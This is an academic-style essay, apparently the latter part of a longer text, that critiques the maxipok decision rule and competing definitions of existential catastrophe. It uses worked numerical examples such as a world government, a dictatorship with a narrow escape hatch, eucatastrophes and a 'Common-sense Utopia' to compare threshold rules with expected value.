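|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| World government | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Inspection treaty | 95% | 45% | 0.70 |

The treaty is by far the best option, yet it comes second at every threshold. Compromises often do well by every standard without being the best by any. A follower of maxipok would therefore reject the treaty whichever threshold a defender chose.

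If every future is worth almost exactly 0 or almost exactly 1, the chance of exceeding a threshold is nearly the same wherever the threshold lies, so one threshold is enough. This is why Dichotomy would support maxipok. But Strong World Government comes close to satisfying Dichotomy, because its only possible futures are worth 0, 0.95 and 1, which would look like two clusters on a graph.

MacAskill and Assadi say that Dichotomy leads to maxipok if we can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. A difference of 0.05 is quite small compared with a gap of about 1, but maxipok still fails here because the decision changes the probability of extinction by only 0.01. For maxipok to be safe, the upper cluster of good futures could be no wider than about 0.01, and it would have to be narrower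 still if people could change the risk by less.

In place of maxipok, *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's choices could shift the expected value of Earth-originating life by 0.1% or more. Strong World Government qualifies, since the decision changes expected value by about 4%. This is also a threshold, but people would use it to decide which questions deserve attention and could then compare the answers by their full expected value, which avoids the errors in the table of governments. However, people would have to estimate expected value to tell whether a question qualifies, and critics find the same difficulty in the broad definition.

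### Thresholds in decision theory

The philosopher Martin Peterson gave a formal definition of catastrophe in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion* (2002). As Stefánsson restates it in *Catastrophic Risk*, an outcome is catastrophic for someone if its utility, a number for how desirable they find it, is no higher than some fixed value. This is the fixed threshold again. Stefánsson notes that Peterson also considered measuring how far an outcome falls below the highest expected utility available. The threshold would then vary from choice to choice, much as it does when *t* is set at 1 − *p*.

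Stefánsson explains that, for someone who maximises expected utility, an outcome below the line matters only through its effect on the average, like any other outcome. Cutting the risk of a given catastrophe from 1% to 0% is therefore worth exactly as much as cutting it from 51% to 50%. He adds that one might wonder whether this is right for catastrophes. The world government may appeal partly because it removes the last percentage point of risk and makes survival certain. But to justify forming it on those grounds, we would have to value removing that point at five times its contribution to expected value.

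A fixed threshold also makes the verdict depend on what counts as one outcome. Stefánsson compares a train accident that killed 155 people in Austria with the country's road deaths that year, which he puts at 552. A regional governor called the train accident a catastrophe. Few people would call any single road death a national catastrophe, but if one decision to raise the speed limit caused 155 road deaths, we might well consider those deaths together a national catastrophe.

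The same thing can happen to the future as a whole. A series of permanent measures could each remove a separate 1% risk of extinction and cost 5% of whatever value remains. With the threshold at 0.1, maxipok favours the first forty-four, which leave a future worth about 0.105, and forbids the forty-fifth, which would reduce it to just under 0.1. Refusing all forty-four would have had an expected value of about 0.64. If all forty-five were proposed as a single package, maxipok would forbid the package. Refusal has the higher expected value whether the measures are proposed separately or together.

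The decision analyst Ralph Keeney's definition avoids a fixed line, but it doesn't help maxipok. Of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, it counts the one with a lower probability of killing more people as more catastrophic. Stefánsson points out that "deaths" can stand for the loss of any good. On that reading, a 1% chance of losing the whole future is more catastrophic than a certain loss of 1% of it. Someone averse to catastrophe in Keeney's sense might therefore give up somewhat more than 1% of the future to remove the risk. But the definition only ranks risks with equal expected losses. The expected losses in Strong World Government differ, so we can't use it to decide whether 5% is too much.

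The legal scholar Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as an event whose harm is so great and sudden that it seems to break with everything leading up to it. Stefánsson thinks that if catastrophes were different in kind from other losses, it might be rational to handle them by some method other than expected utility. But a slow decline in diversity is not sudden, and neither is the gradual erosion of everything we value, which Bostrom counted as an existential disaster from the start, so Posner's definition would leave out some cases that the broad definition was meant to include.

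Peterson's main result was that several attractive requirements for a catastrophe-averse rule contradict one another. He concluded that we should give up "rigid" catastrophe aversion, including maximin and some versions of the precautionary principle. That principle calls for measures against a possible catastrophe before science has fully established its cause. In a later paper he considered a rule very close to maxipok, which prefers the act less likely to have a fatal outcome and is indifferent if the acts are equally likely to have one. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that this rule conflicts with the modest principle that, other things being equal, a worse outcome should be less likely.

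Suppose that two plans each carry a 1% risk of extinction. The first has a 60% chance of a future worth 0.5 and a 39% chance of one worth 1. The second has a 39% chance of a future worth 0.5 and a 60% chance of one worth 1. The second plan is plainly better, but under Peterson's rule we should be indifferent between them.

A tie-breaker that favours the better future whenever the chances of catastrophe are equal would easily fix this problem for Maxipok. Stewart accepts that a supporter of precaution might drop the requirement of indifference in some such way. But the tie-breaker doesn't help with Strong World Government, where the chances aren't equal. The amended rule would still favour the government even if it reduced the risk of extinction by only one in a billion.

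Some people may want that, because accepting any avoidable risk of extinction for a better future seems reckless to them. Stefánsson replies to a similar worry by pointing out that we regularly accept small risks of death for moderate benefits, as when someone crosses the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Extinction is vastly worse than one death, but permanently losing 5% of the future's value is also vastly worse than losing $10.

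Another defence is that the likelihoods and values involved can't be quantified. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, argued that Peterson's assumptions were too restrictive, since people most need precaution when they can't compare the likelihoods or the values involved. A supporter of the world government might similarly argue that survival and cultural diversity have no common scale, so "5%" is meaningless. Stewart shows that the conflict with the modest principle persists even if some likelihoods and values can't be compared, and notes that drawing a substantive line between catastrophic and other outcomes already involves strong assumptions about measurement. If the loss of diversity can't be placed on a scale of value, critics of the government can't put that loss at 5%, but its defenders also can't say that a future without that diversity is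 still above the threshold.

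## A dictatorship with a small chance of escape

Few regimes would be certain to last forever. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Greaves describes a similar case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", and puts the chance of a successful overthrow at about 1%.

Under the broad definition, the loss of potential has to be permanent, so it isn't clear whether such a takeover is an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think either answer is strange. We have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as to prevent any existential catastrophe, so it seems wrong to deny that it is one. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes and recovers, we will have called a loss permanent when it wasn't.

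Under what Greaves calls an *ex post* definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The takeover then has around a 99% probability of being a catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable way to define the term, although nobody living under the regime could be sure whether a catastrophe had happened. It also has the odd consequence that helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe, because it can change who is later born and so might lead to a permanent dictatorship a century from now. To avoid this, Greaves turns to definitions based on what an event does to our prospects at the time.

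### When "permanent" is too strong

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that "permanent" is too strong a word even when humanity is sure to recover. If civilisation were severely crippled for millions or even billions of years but eventually recovered, this wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe.

How much this matters depends on how long the future could have been. If it would have lasted 1.5 billion years, with its value spread evenly, a civilisation that achieved almost nothing for the first billion would have lost about two-thirds of that value. If it would have lasted a trillion years, the loss would be only 0.1%. Permanence is therefore a rough proxy for the share of the future's value that we lose, which is what we care about.

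Most people who write about these risks don't require strict permanence. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, quotes a passage of *The Precipice* in which Ord includes cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery". Lock-in also requires only that escape is extremely unlikely. Requiring strict permanence might exclude every dictatorship. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, so even an AI dictator whose goals never changed might eventually do something that let people escape.

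A defender can therefore accept that a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape still counts as an existential catastrophe. But "extremely unlikely" and "remote" are matters of degree, and the definition needs to account for that.

### Three readings of "potential"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to the idea of potential, which "isn't binary". The regime in Example B reduces humanity's potential without eliminating it. Greaves considers three ways to say how much potential remains and accepts only one.

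We could read "potential" as the value of the best future that is still possible. Ord's test, which we applied to the world government, relies on this reading. Greaves objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation (a random event at the smallest physical scale) could in principle restore humanity atom by atom, so our potential would never fall. The dictatorship raises the same problem in a more ordinary way. As long as there is a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading our potential has not fallen.

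Greaves argues that what makes a possibility realistic is its probability, so counting only realistic possibilities would require a cut-off. If the cut-off were 1%, a regime with a 1.1% chance of overthrow would leave our potential intact and one with a 0.9% chance would destroy it. It makes more sense to weight each possible future by its probability, which gives us expected value, the reading Greaves accepts. On this reading, the takeover drastically reduces our potential because it moves nearly all the probability from very good futures to very bad ones.

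She also considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This is closer to how we talk about a child's potential, meaning what the child could achieve, which may be much more than we expect. However, this definition would exclude many of the cases that worry people most, because many catastrophes would be catastrophes precisely because people didn't do what they should. If everyone under a dictatorship acted as well as possible, the dictator would resign, so the takeover would do little damage to our potential. We could assume good behaviour only from the dictator's subjects, but that wouldn't help if most people willingly gave up a good future.

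None of this settles what is valuable. Torres notes that a transhumanist, who wants technology to take us beyond our present nature, might measure our potential by growth and technical progress, while an anarcho-primitivist might say we will fulfil it only by returning to hunting and gathering. They would disagree just as much about expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this and use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world.

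### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves gives a more exact version. Let *E* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*_C its expected value if event C happens, and *E*_X its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

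*E* − *E*_C > α(*E* − *E*_X).

The left side is the expected value the event would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value extinction would destroy. The event is a catastrophe if the first loss is more than a fraction α of the second. Greaves says that α might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept is vague in the same way.

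On this scale, extinction is worth 0, so the condition becomes *E*_C < (1 − α)*E*. With α at 50%, an event is a catastrophe if it leaves less than half the expected value we had before. Because this threshold is a share of our current expected value, it falls as our prospects get worse, unlike the threshold used for the world government, which was a fixed share of the benchmark.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the future has an expected value of 0.8 before the takeover. Afterwards there is a 1% chance that people escape to a future worth 1, and a 99% chance that the regime lasts and the future is worth 0.001. The new expected value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Later the regime finds and repairs the weakness that would have allowed people to escape.

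| Stage | Expected value | Share of the previous expected value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 0.8 | |
| Under the regime, with a 1% chance of escape | About 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Under the regime, with no chance of escape | 0.001 | 90.9% |

Both losses are above 90%, so humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes whether α is 50% or 90%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reach the same conclusion about a regime from which the hope of escape later disappears. Counting two catastrophes sounds odd but is sensible, because people lost nearly everything at the takeover and then nearly all of what remained.

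However, the two catastrophes differ greatly in how bad they are, which a simple count would not show. The takeover destroys 0.789 and the end of hope destroys 0.010, so the takeover is nearly eighty times worse. Cutting the risk of the takeover by two percentage points would be worth more than preventing a certain end to hope later.

Greaves's preferred definition restores the word "permanent", mainly to exclude an enormous but brief episode of suffering. She suggests checking, for every later date, whether the future from that date onwards has lost a large fraction of its expected value. The escape hatch case counts as an existential catastrophe on this test, because at the time of the takeover we expect the future to be far worse at every later date, even though it may turn out otherwise. The disaster that cripples Torres's civilisation costs two-thirds of all future value, but it does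 not count if recovery is certain, because the future from the recovery onwards is as good as ever. Greaves adds the condition to focus attention on realistic cases, so someone who thought Torres's case realistic would have a good reason to drop the condition.

### Discovering a catastrophe and causing one

Expected value depends on our probabilities, which can change when we learn something even if nothing else in the world has changed. Greaves illustrates the problem with a case called Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms, hoping to overthrow it within people's lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. The problem arises if everyone else finds out.

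Suppose the resistance thinks it has a 60% chance of success, with freedom worth 1 and a permanent dictatorship worth 0.001. On its evidence, the expected value of the future is about 0.6. If it then discovers that the dictatorship is locked in, the expected value drops by more than 99%, to 0.001. The discovery reveals damage that the takeover had already done.

Whether the discovery counts as a catastrophe depends on how we work out *E*_C. One method is conditioning, which means updating on the news that C has happened. News of the lock-in is strong evidence that the future will be terrible, so under this method the discovery is a catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what would follow if C happened and everything before it stayed the same. If the regime can in fact be overthrown, evidence of a lock-in would be misleading and wouldn't change that. The resistance's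 chance therefore stays at 60%, and the discovery is not a catastrophe. This assumes that people would keep resisting. If the evidence led them to give up, it would cause some of the damage, and we would be right to count that part.

Greaves doubts that much would go wrong in practice if we counted the discovery as a catastrophe, because we can't reduce the chance of discovering bad news without also reducing the chance of discovering good news. That should reassure someone who maximises expected value, but not someone who follows maxipok. If the resistance investigates, it has a 40% chance of learning that it can't win and a 60% chance of learning that it can. Under maxipok, the good news wouldn't offset the bad, so the safest course would be never to investigate. A defender of the rule therefore has more reason than Greaves to insist on imaging.

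Readers raised a similar worry in an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, and one complained that the definition would encourage people to keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. The reply was that the report specifies objective probabilities, which don't depend on what the people involved know, and that we could think of these as the probabilities a well-informed but not perfectly informed outsider would assign. Such an outsider might already know about the lock-in, in which case their estimate wouldn't change when the resistance found out.

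Greaves takes objective chances seriously as an alternative. They can't be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, whatever actually happens had a probability of 1 all along. They would have to come from a less detailed description of the world, like the one President Kennedy used when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. She prefers probabilities based on the evaluator's evidence, combined with imaging, mainly because it is hard to say which less detailed description to use.

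A drawback of her choice is that the verdict depends on when it is made. If a lock-in happened in 2010 and everyone knew about it, by 2023 people's probabilities would already reflect it, and supposing that it had happened would change nothing. Greaves suggests judging a lock-in by the evidence people had before it happened.

### How the rule still differs from expected value

Maxipok still differs from maximising expected value, even though existential catastrophe now means a large loss of expected value, because it treats all catastrophes alike and ignores every smaller loss.

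Suppose the world has to choose who will control a dangerous technology. The figures are again invented. If a single authority controls it, there is a 10% chance of a takeover that would destroy 95% of the future's value. If several governments share control, there is an 11% chance that they become an oligarchy that would destroy 55% of that value. The future is worth 1 if neither happens. With α at 50%, both outcomes are existential catastrophes.

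| Arrangement | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value after a catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single authority | 90% | 0.05 | 0.905 |
| Shared control | 89% | 0.45 | About 0.94 |

Maxipok favours the single authority because it is slightly less likely to end in catastrophe. Shared control has the higher expected value because a catastrophe under it would be much less severe. The rule therefore isn't vacuous in the sense of always ranking options as expected value does, but here its ranking is wrong.

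The example also reveals a limit to the way MacAskill and Assadi divide up an action's value. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the improvement an action makes over doing nothing into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is without one. If *P* is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* is the average value of the future when we do, the improvement made by action *x* over baseline *b* is

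(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

Relative to shared control, the single authority has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of zero, because a future without a catastrophe is worth 1 in both cases. The single authority therefore ranks higher under this formula, even though its expected value is about 0.035 lower. The formula is exact only if every catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, and the oligarchy, which counts as a catastrophe here, leaves one worth 0.45.

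Raising α to 90% would correct the rule's answer in this case. The oligarchy would no longer count as a catastrophe, so shared control would be certain to avoid one. Every remaining catastrophe would leave less than a tenth of expected value, so treating them all alike would do less harm. But then a loss of 85% wouldn't count, and the rule would again have the problems of a fixed threshold.

Losses that come one at a time raise a further problem. Suppose that five unconnected changes each permanently destroy 20% of whatever expected value remains. A future worth 1 falls to 0.8, then 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and finally 0.33. The world has lost 67% of its expected value, but no existential catastrophe has happened, because no single change took more than half of what remained. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the fourth change would have counted as one. If the threshold moves with expected value, there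 is no limit to how much can be lost this way, and ten successive losses of just under half would leave about a thousandth of the original value.

A follower of maxipok would have no reason to prevent any of the five changes, even though preventing just one would raise the future's value from 0.33 to 0.41. That gain of 0.08 is as large as the gain from removing an 8% risk of extinction from a civilisation otherwise heading for the benchmark. Convergence Analysis would call such losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant.

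The definition does better when one change leads to the others. If the first change made the other four inevitable, expected value would fall to 0.33 immediately, and the first change would be a catastrophe even though most of the damage came later. Ord treats climate change this way, dating the catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come this century even if the worst effects come long afterwards. The later losses fall outside the definition only when nobody could have foreseen them.

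A defender could count the five changes together as one catastrophe. But the person deciding whether to allow the fifth change is responsible for only that one. If we count it as a catastrophe because of the four before it, we will also have to decide how far back to go and which earlier losses to include, which is harder than comparing 0.33 with 0.41.

The new definition does strengthen the separate complaint that nobody can apply the rule without first calculating expected value, since catastrophes are now defined by a loss of expected value.

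Rough limits are still enough in clear cases. If a regime has at most a 1% chance of falling, and a future under it would be worth no more than 0.1, then expected value after the takeover is at most about 0.11. The takeover therefore destroys more than half of expected value if it was at least 0.22 beforehand.

### Eucatastrophes and the choice of baseline

If humanity escapes the regime, expected value rises from about 0.011 to 1. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe. Their main example is the origin of life, which may have made the planet's future far more valuable. Greaves requires the event to at least roughly double expected value.

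This solves the puzzle about Example B. The takeover was an existential catastrophe because it damaged our prospects. It still counts as one even though the escape, a eucatastrophe, later restored them.

Whether we call a turning point a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe depends on what we expected beforehand. Suppose the future will be worth 1 if people govern the first space settlements well and 0.1 if they govern them badly. This table uses invented probabilities to show how each result would change expected value.

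| Chance of going well | Expected value beforehand | Change if it goes well | Change if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.955 | +5% | −90% |
| 50% | 0.55 | +82% | −82% |
| 5% | 0.145 | +590% | −31% |

When the chances are even, success is a eucatastrophe and failure is a catastrophe, so, as Greaves points out, reducing the risk of catastrophe is the same as increasing the hope of eucatastrophe. When success is almost certain, only failure would be a dramatic change. When success is very unlikely, failure isn't a catastrophe if α is 50%, because we never expected much better, even though it leaves the same future, worth 0.1, as in the other rows.

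People can't stop a disaster from counting as an existential catastrophe by making it more likely in one step, because that step would itself be a catastrophe. For example, a policy that cut the chance of success from 50% to 5% would reduce expected value from 0.55 to 0.145, a loss of 74%. But, alarmingly, a series of smaller steps could have the same effect without any of them losing half of the remaining expected value.

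Measuring losses against the best possible future avoids this, since failure then loses 90% in every row. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition this way and note that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is then a catastrophe. They find that unnatural because we tend to think about events rather than things that never happen. If life could have arisen on some planet but didn't, it would be strange to call the billions of years without it a catastrophe.

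The choice of baseline matters a great deal to people already living under the regime. If an okay outcome requires that no existential catastrophe ever happens, the takeover has made an okay outcome impossible, and maxipok gives them no guidance. They could start again and try to avoid any further catastrophes. But suppose their 1% chance of escape is made up of tiny chances spread over the whole future, so it fades too slowly for any one event to remove much of it. They could instead stage an uprising with a 30% chance of success, knowing that failure would leave no chance of escape.

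| Choice | Chance of a further catastrophic event | Chance of escape | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 1% | About 0.011 |
| Stage an uprising | 70% | 30% | About 0.30 |

Someone who only wanted to avoid further catastrophes would wait, even though the uprising has more than twenty times the expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that we should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes. That is good advice, but maxipok doesn't include it, and anyone who adds it needs a way to compare a 30% chance of a eucatastrophe with a 70% chance of a catastrophe, such as expected value.

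A defender of the rule would do better to apply it to whole futures instead of events. Bostrom's wording allows this, since he wrote about the probability of an okay outcome. A future in which people escape from the regime and flourish from then on is an okay outcome, however bad the takeover looked at the time, so maxipok favours the uprising by 30% to 1%. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing whether the takeover will be permanent, only how probable that is.

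## A happy future that falls far short of the best possible

A defender who applies maxipok to whole futures needs a benchmark to measure them against. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for a future in which everyone is happy, but it hardly matters for a brutal dictatorship, which falls far below any benchmark we might pick.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calls a future "dismally" flawed if it realises only a small part of the value humanity could have achieved. One kind is "unconsummated realisation", in which a civilisation develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. For example, machines without consciousness might replace us, leaving great wealth but nobody to enjoy it. The same category also includes futures with vast numbers of very happy minds, if some other crucial ingredient of the best future is missing.

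*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future called Common-sense Utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would call this a triumph. But if the best possible future is much better still, Bostrom's definition counts Common-sense Utopia as an existential catastrophe, as it does a stable, intolerant world government.

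### The utopia and the gamble

Suppose, with invented figures, that the utopia would be permanent and worth 1% of the best possible future, and that the threshold is 10%. People can either have the utopia for certain or use a technology that has a 0.1% chance of producing the best possible future and a 99.9% chance of causing painless extinction.

The utopia counts as an existential catastrophe, so choosing it gives no chance of an okay outcome. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance, so maxipok favours the gamble. But the utopia has the higher expected value, at 0.01 compared with 0.001 for the gamble. A follower of maxipok would accept even a one in a million chance of the best future, although the utopia's expected value would then be ten thousand times higher.

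MacAskill and Assadi use the same odds to test our intuitions, and report that no future seems good enough to them to justify the gamble. Whether the gamble would lower expected value depends on what fraction of the best future's value the utopia has.

| Utopia's share of the best future | Maxipok, threshold 10% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Utopia (100% against 0.1%) | Utopia (0.5 against 0.001) |
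| 1% | Gamble (0% against 0.1%) | Utopia (0.01 against 0.001) |
| 0.01% | Gamble (0% against 0.1%) | Gamble (0.0001 against 0.001) |

The two rules disagree only when the share is between 0.1% and 10%. If it is below 0.1%, expected value favours the gamble too, so someone appalled by the gamble can't blame the definition of catastrophe.

They could instead question the utopia's 1% share. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's essay "No Easy Eutopia", in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), defines a future as worth 1% of the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best one and a 99% chance of extinction. So anyone who values the utopia at 1% already judges it better than a 0.1% chance of the best future, and would act against that judgement by following maxipok. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it may be wrong to take even a gamble with the higher value, because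 it risks other people's lives.

### A benchmark nearer the present

A defender could avoid calling the utopia a catastrophe by choosing a more modest benchmark. The utopia is a great success compared with today's world continued indefinitely. Greaves instead uses the expected value of the future, as do Cotton-Barratt and Ord. This benchmark also makes some allowance for how badly things may go.

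MacAskill thinks we have a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if we do, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we use 80% and 10%, and give the best feasible future a value of 1, the expected value of the future is 0.08. If an outcome is okay when it reaches a tenth of that, or 0.008, then a utopia worth 0.01 counts as okay.

Any other permanent arrangement worth 0.01 also clears the threshold of 0.008, whatever people gave up for it. Suppose they find a plan with a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of extinction. If the threshold stays at 0.008, maxipok favours the utopia because it is certain to avoid existential catastrophe, while the plan has only a 99% chance of doing so. Yet the plan is worth 0.99 and the utopia 0.01. Updating the benchmark to 0.99 once people expect to follow the plan would fix this, but the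 same happy world would then change from a success to a catastrophe because a better option turned up. Resetting the threshold for each choice has the same problem.

Expected value can also be a demanding benchmark. Suppose people have a 98% chance of settling permanently for a utopia worth 0.0001 and a 2% chance of achieving the best future, worth 1. The expected value is about 0.02, nearly all of it from the unlikely outcome. If they settle for the utopia, they lose 99.5% of expected value, even though everyone thought this would happen. In an online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one reader doubted that such a loss should be called a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom has this situation in mind, where a small chance of colonising the galaxy accounts for much of the expected value. On this view, getting stuck should count as a catastrophe even if billions of people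 have good lives.

People also disagree about how large a loss has to be to count as drastic. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, one participant apparently counts a loss of 10% as an existential catastrophe. Another replies that some longtermists would consider 90% of the possible value "basically an existential win", and that some survey respondents took a drastic reduction to mean at least 30% or 50%. A utopia worth 1% of the benchmark would be an existential catastrophe under any of these thresholds. The choice of benchmark can matter much more, because nobody knows whether the best possible future is twice as good as a given utopia or trillions of times better.

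### How much better could the best future be?

A happy civilisation could fall short by using too few resources or by using them on the wrong things. If value grows in proportion to the resources used, the two effects multiply. A civilisation that uses a tenth of the available resources, and uses them a tenth as well as possible, achieves 1% of the value of the best possible future.

The first shortfall could be enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A utopia around a single star would achieve about one part in 10²². A one in a billion chance of the best future would then be vastly better than a guarantee of that utopia.

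The second shortfall depends on a hypothesis that MacAskill and Assadi call Extremity of the Best, which they consider because it would support Dichotomy. It holds that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value than almost any other likely use. They call whatever good this use produces "valorium". To make the hypothesis precise, they take the uses that future people might actually make of resources, exclude any that are harmful or close to the best, and average the value per unit of resources across the rest. The hypothesis is true if this average is less than a thousandth of what the best uses achieve. If so, a civilisation could fill every galaxy with ordinary happy lives and still fall below almost any threshold we might choose.

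The hypothesis doesn't follow from the fact that the best arrangements of matter are far better than nearly all the others. Almost every possible arrangement is worthless, but nobody is going to arrange matter at random. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no possible arrangement is a working car either, which is no reason to think General Motors will fail to make one.

Better evidence comes from people who have had extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have "sacrificed all the rest of life for a few hours" of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and many gave much higher ratios. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that Russell and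 Dostoevsky were exaggerating, but they point out that the two men had very similar brains and other kinds of mind might be capable of much more.

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, provides some evidence on the other side. Perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each equal step in sensation takes a larger increase in the stimulus than the one before. Some evidence suggests that pleasure works the same way. But this could be true within each kind of experience while the differences between kinds remain huge. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, yet either may be thousands of times better than eating ice cream.

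MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice between two ways to spend ten years. In the first, your experience is continuously as good as the best experiences of your life. In the second, you have three days of the best experience possible for any being, and the rest is neutral. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years, so if you prefer the first, you apparently don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than your own best. Most of us would probably choose the first or be unsure.

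We may be bad at imagining such experiences, and human life may be a poor guide to them. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes by being killed, but it can't gain anything comparable that quickly. Evolution therefore selected more strongly for intense pain than for intense pleasure, and minds with a different origin might have joys as intense as our worst pains. The comparison is even harder if pleasure isn't all that matters, since nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

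The utopia would be a catastrophe even under a weaker hypothesis. With the threshold at 10%, the best uses of resources need only be more than ten times as good as the utopia's, even if the utopia uses everything available. The thousandfold difference matters for the gamble, because a 0.1% chance of the best future has higher expected value than the utopia only if that future is more than a thousand times as good.

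### No easy eutopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that great futures are rare, at least if nobody makes a serious effort to bring about the best one. Their benchmark is the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future achieves more than half of that benchmark's value, and a "eutopia" at least 90%. A view of what is valuable is "easygoing" if many futures would be mostly great by its standard, and "fussy" if few would.

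They begin by arguing that a society can easily contain a terrible wrong that its members don't notice. Slavery and the subjugation of women were normal for much of history, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. People in Common-sense Utopia might make mistakes just as serious, and often no choice is safe on every reasonable view. They might own digital minds as we own software, which would be wrong if those minds matter morally, even if they enjoy their work. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if there is something especially important about human values. If only conscious experience matters, lives full of friendship and achievement may waste resources that could have produced far more bliss, but if friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a universe of blissful machines could be almost worthless.

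If a future's value is the product of several factors, one such mistake could ruin a future that is otherwise excellent. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, while one better than 999 in every 1,000 is worth about 0.48. If we take 0.48 as the benchmark and count any future worth less than a tenth of it as an existential catastrophe, about 81% of the futures in this model qualify, although none of them involves extinction.

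The model's result depends heavily on how the factors vary. If a free and prosperous society reliably scored 0.9 on all five, its future would be worth 0.59. The factors may also improve together, since a society that reasons well about digital minds will probably reason well about wellbeing. Because the factors are multiplied, one serious flaw can ruin a future, but we still need evidence that such flaws are common.

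The rest of their argument concerns which theories of value are easygoing. A linear theory, on which twice as much of a good thing is twice as good, is fussy because of the two shortfalls above. It also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed Common-sense Utopia. People who find that absurd may prefer a theory on which value has an upper bound. Suppose the upper bound is 1, and each utopia's worth of happiness closes half the remaining gap to it. One utopia is then worth 0.5 and ten are worth about 0.999, so a single utopia is at least half as good as any possible future.

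MacAskill and Assadi object that if the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, what we should do today depends on how well ancient societies and distant aliens have fared. They and Moorhouse also argue that in a universe full of aliens, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total value. Any smooth curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, so a bounded theory would be as fussy in practice as a linear one.

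This second objection works against only some bounded theories. It fails in the example because, however many utopias aliens have built, the first human one closes half the remaining gap to the limit, so it is at least half as good as anything humanity could add. The objection works when value approaches its limit more slowly, as in *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of utopias.

The alternative is to put the bound on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that we must then decide how to combine good things with bad ones. If we total them separately and apply the same bound to each, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose half its value because one star's worth of resources went towards suffering. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound, a future in which a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out a vast amount of happiness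 is no better than extinction, but adding one small utopia makes it a great future.

They conclude that easygoing theories are probably wrong. But they object to the last kind of theory because it has a very strange consequence, and a linear theory that ranks a 0.001% chance of a great future above a guaranteed utopia has one too. Someone could reasonably find the linear theory's consequence harder to accept.

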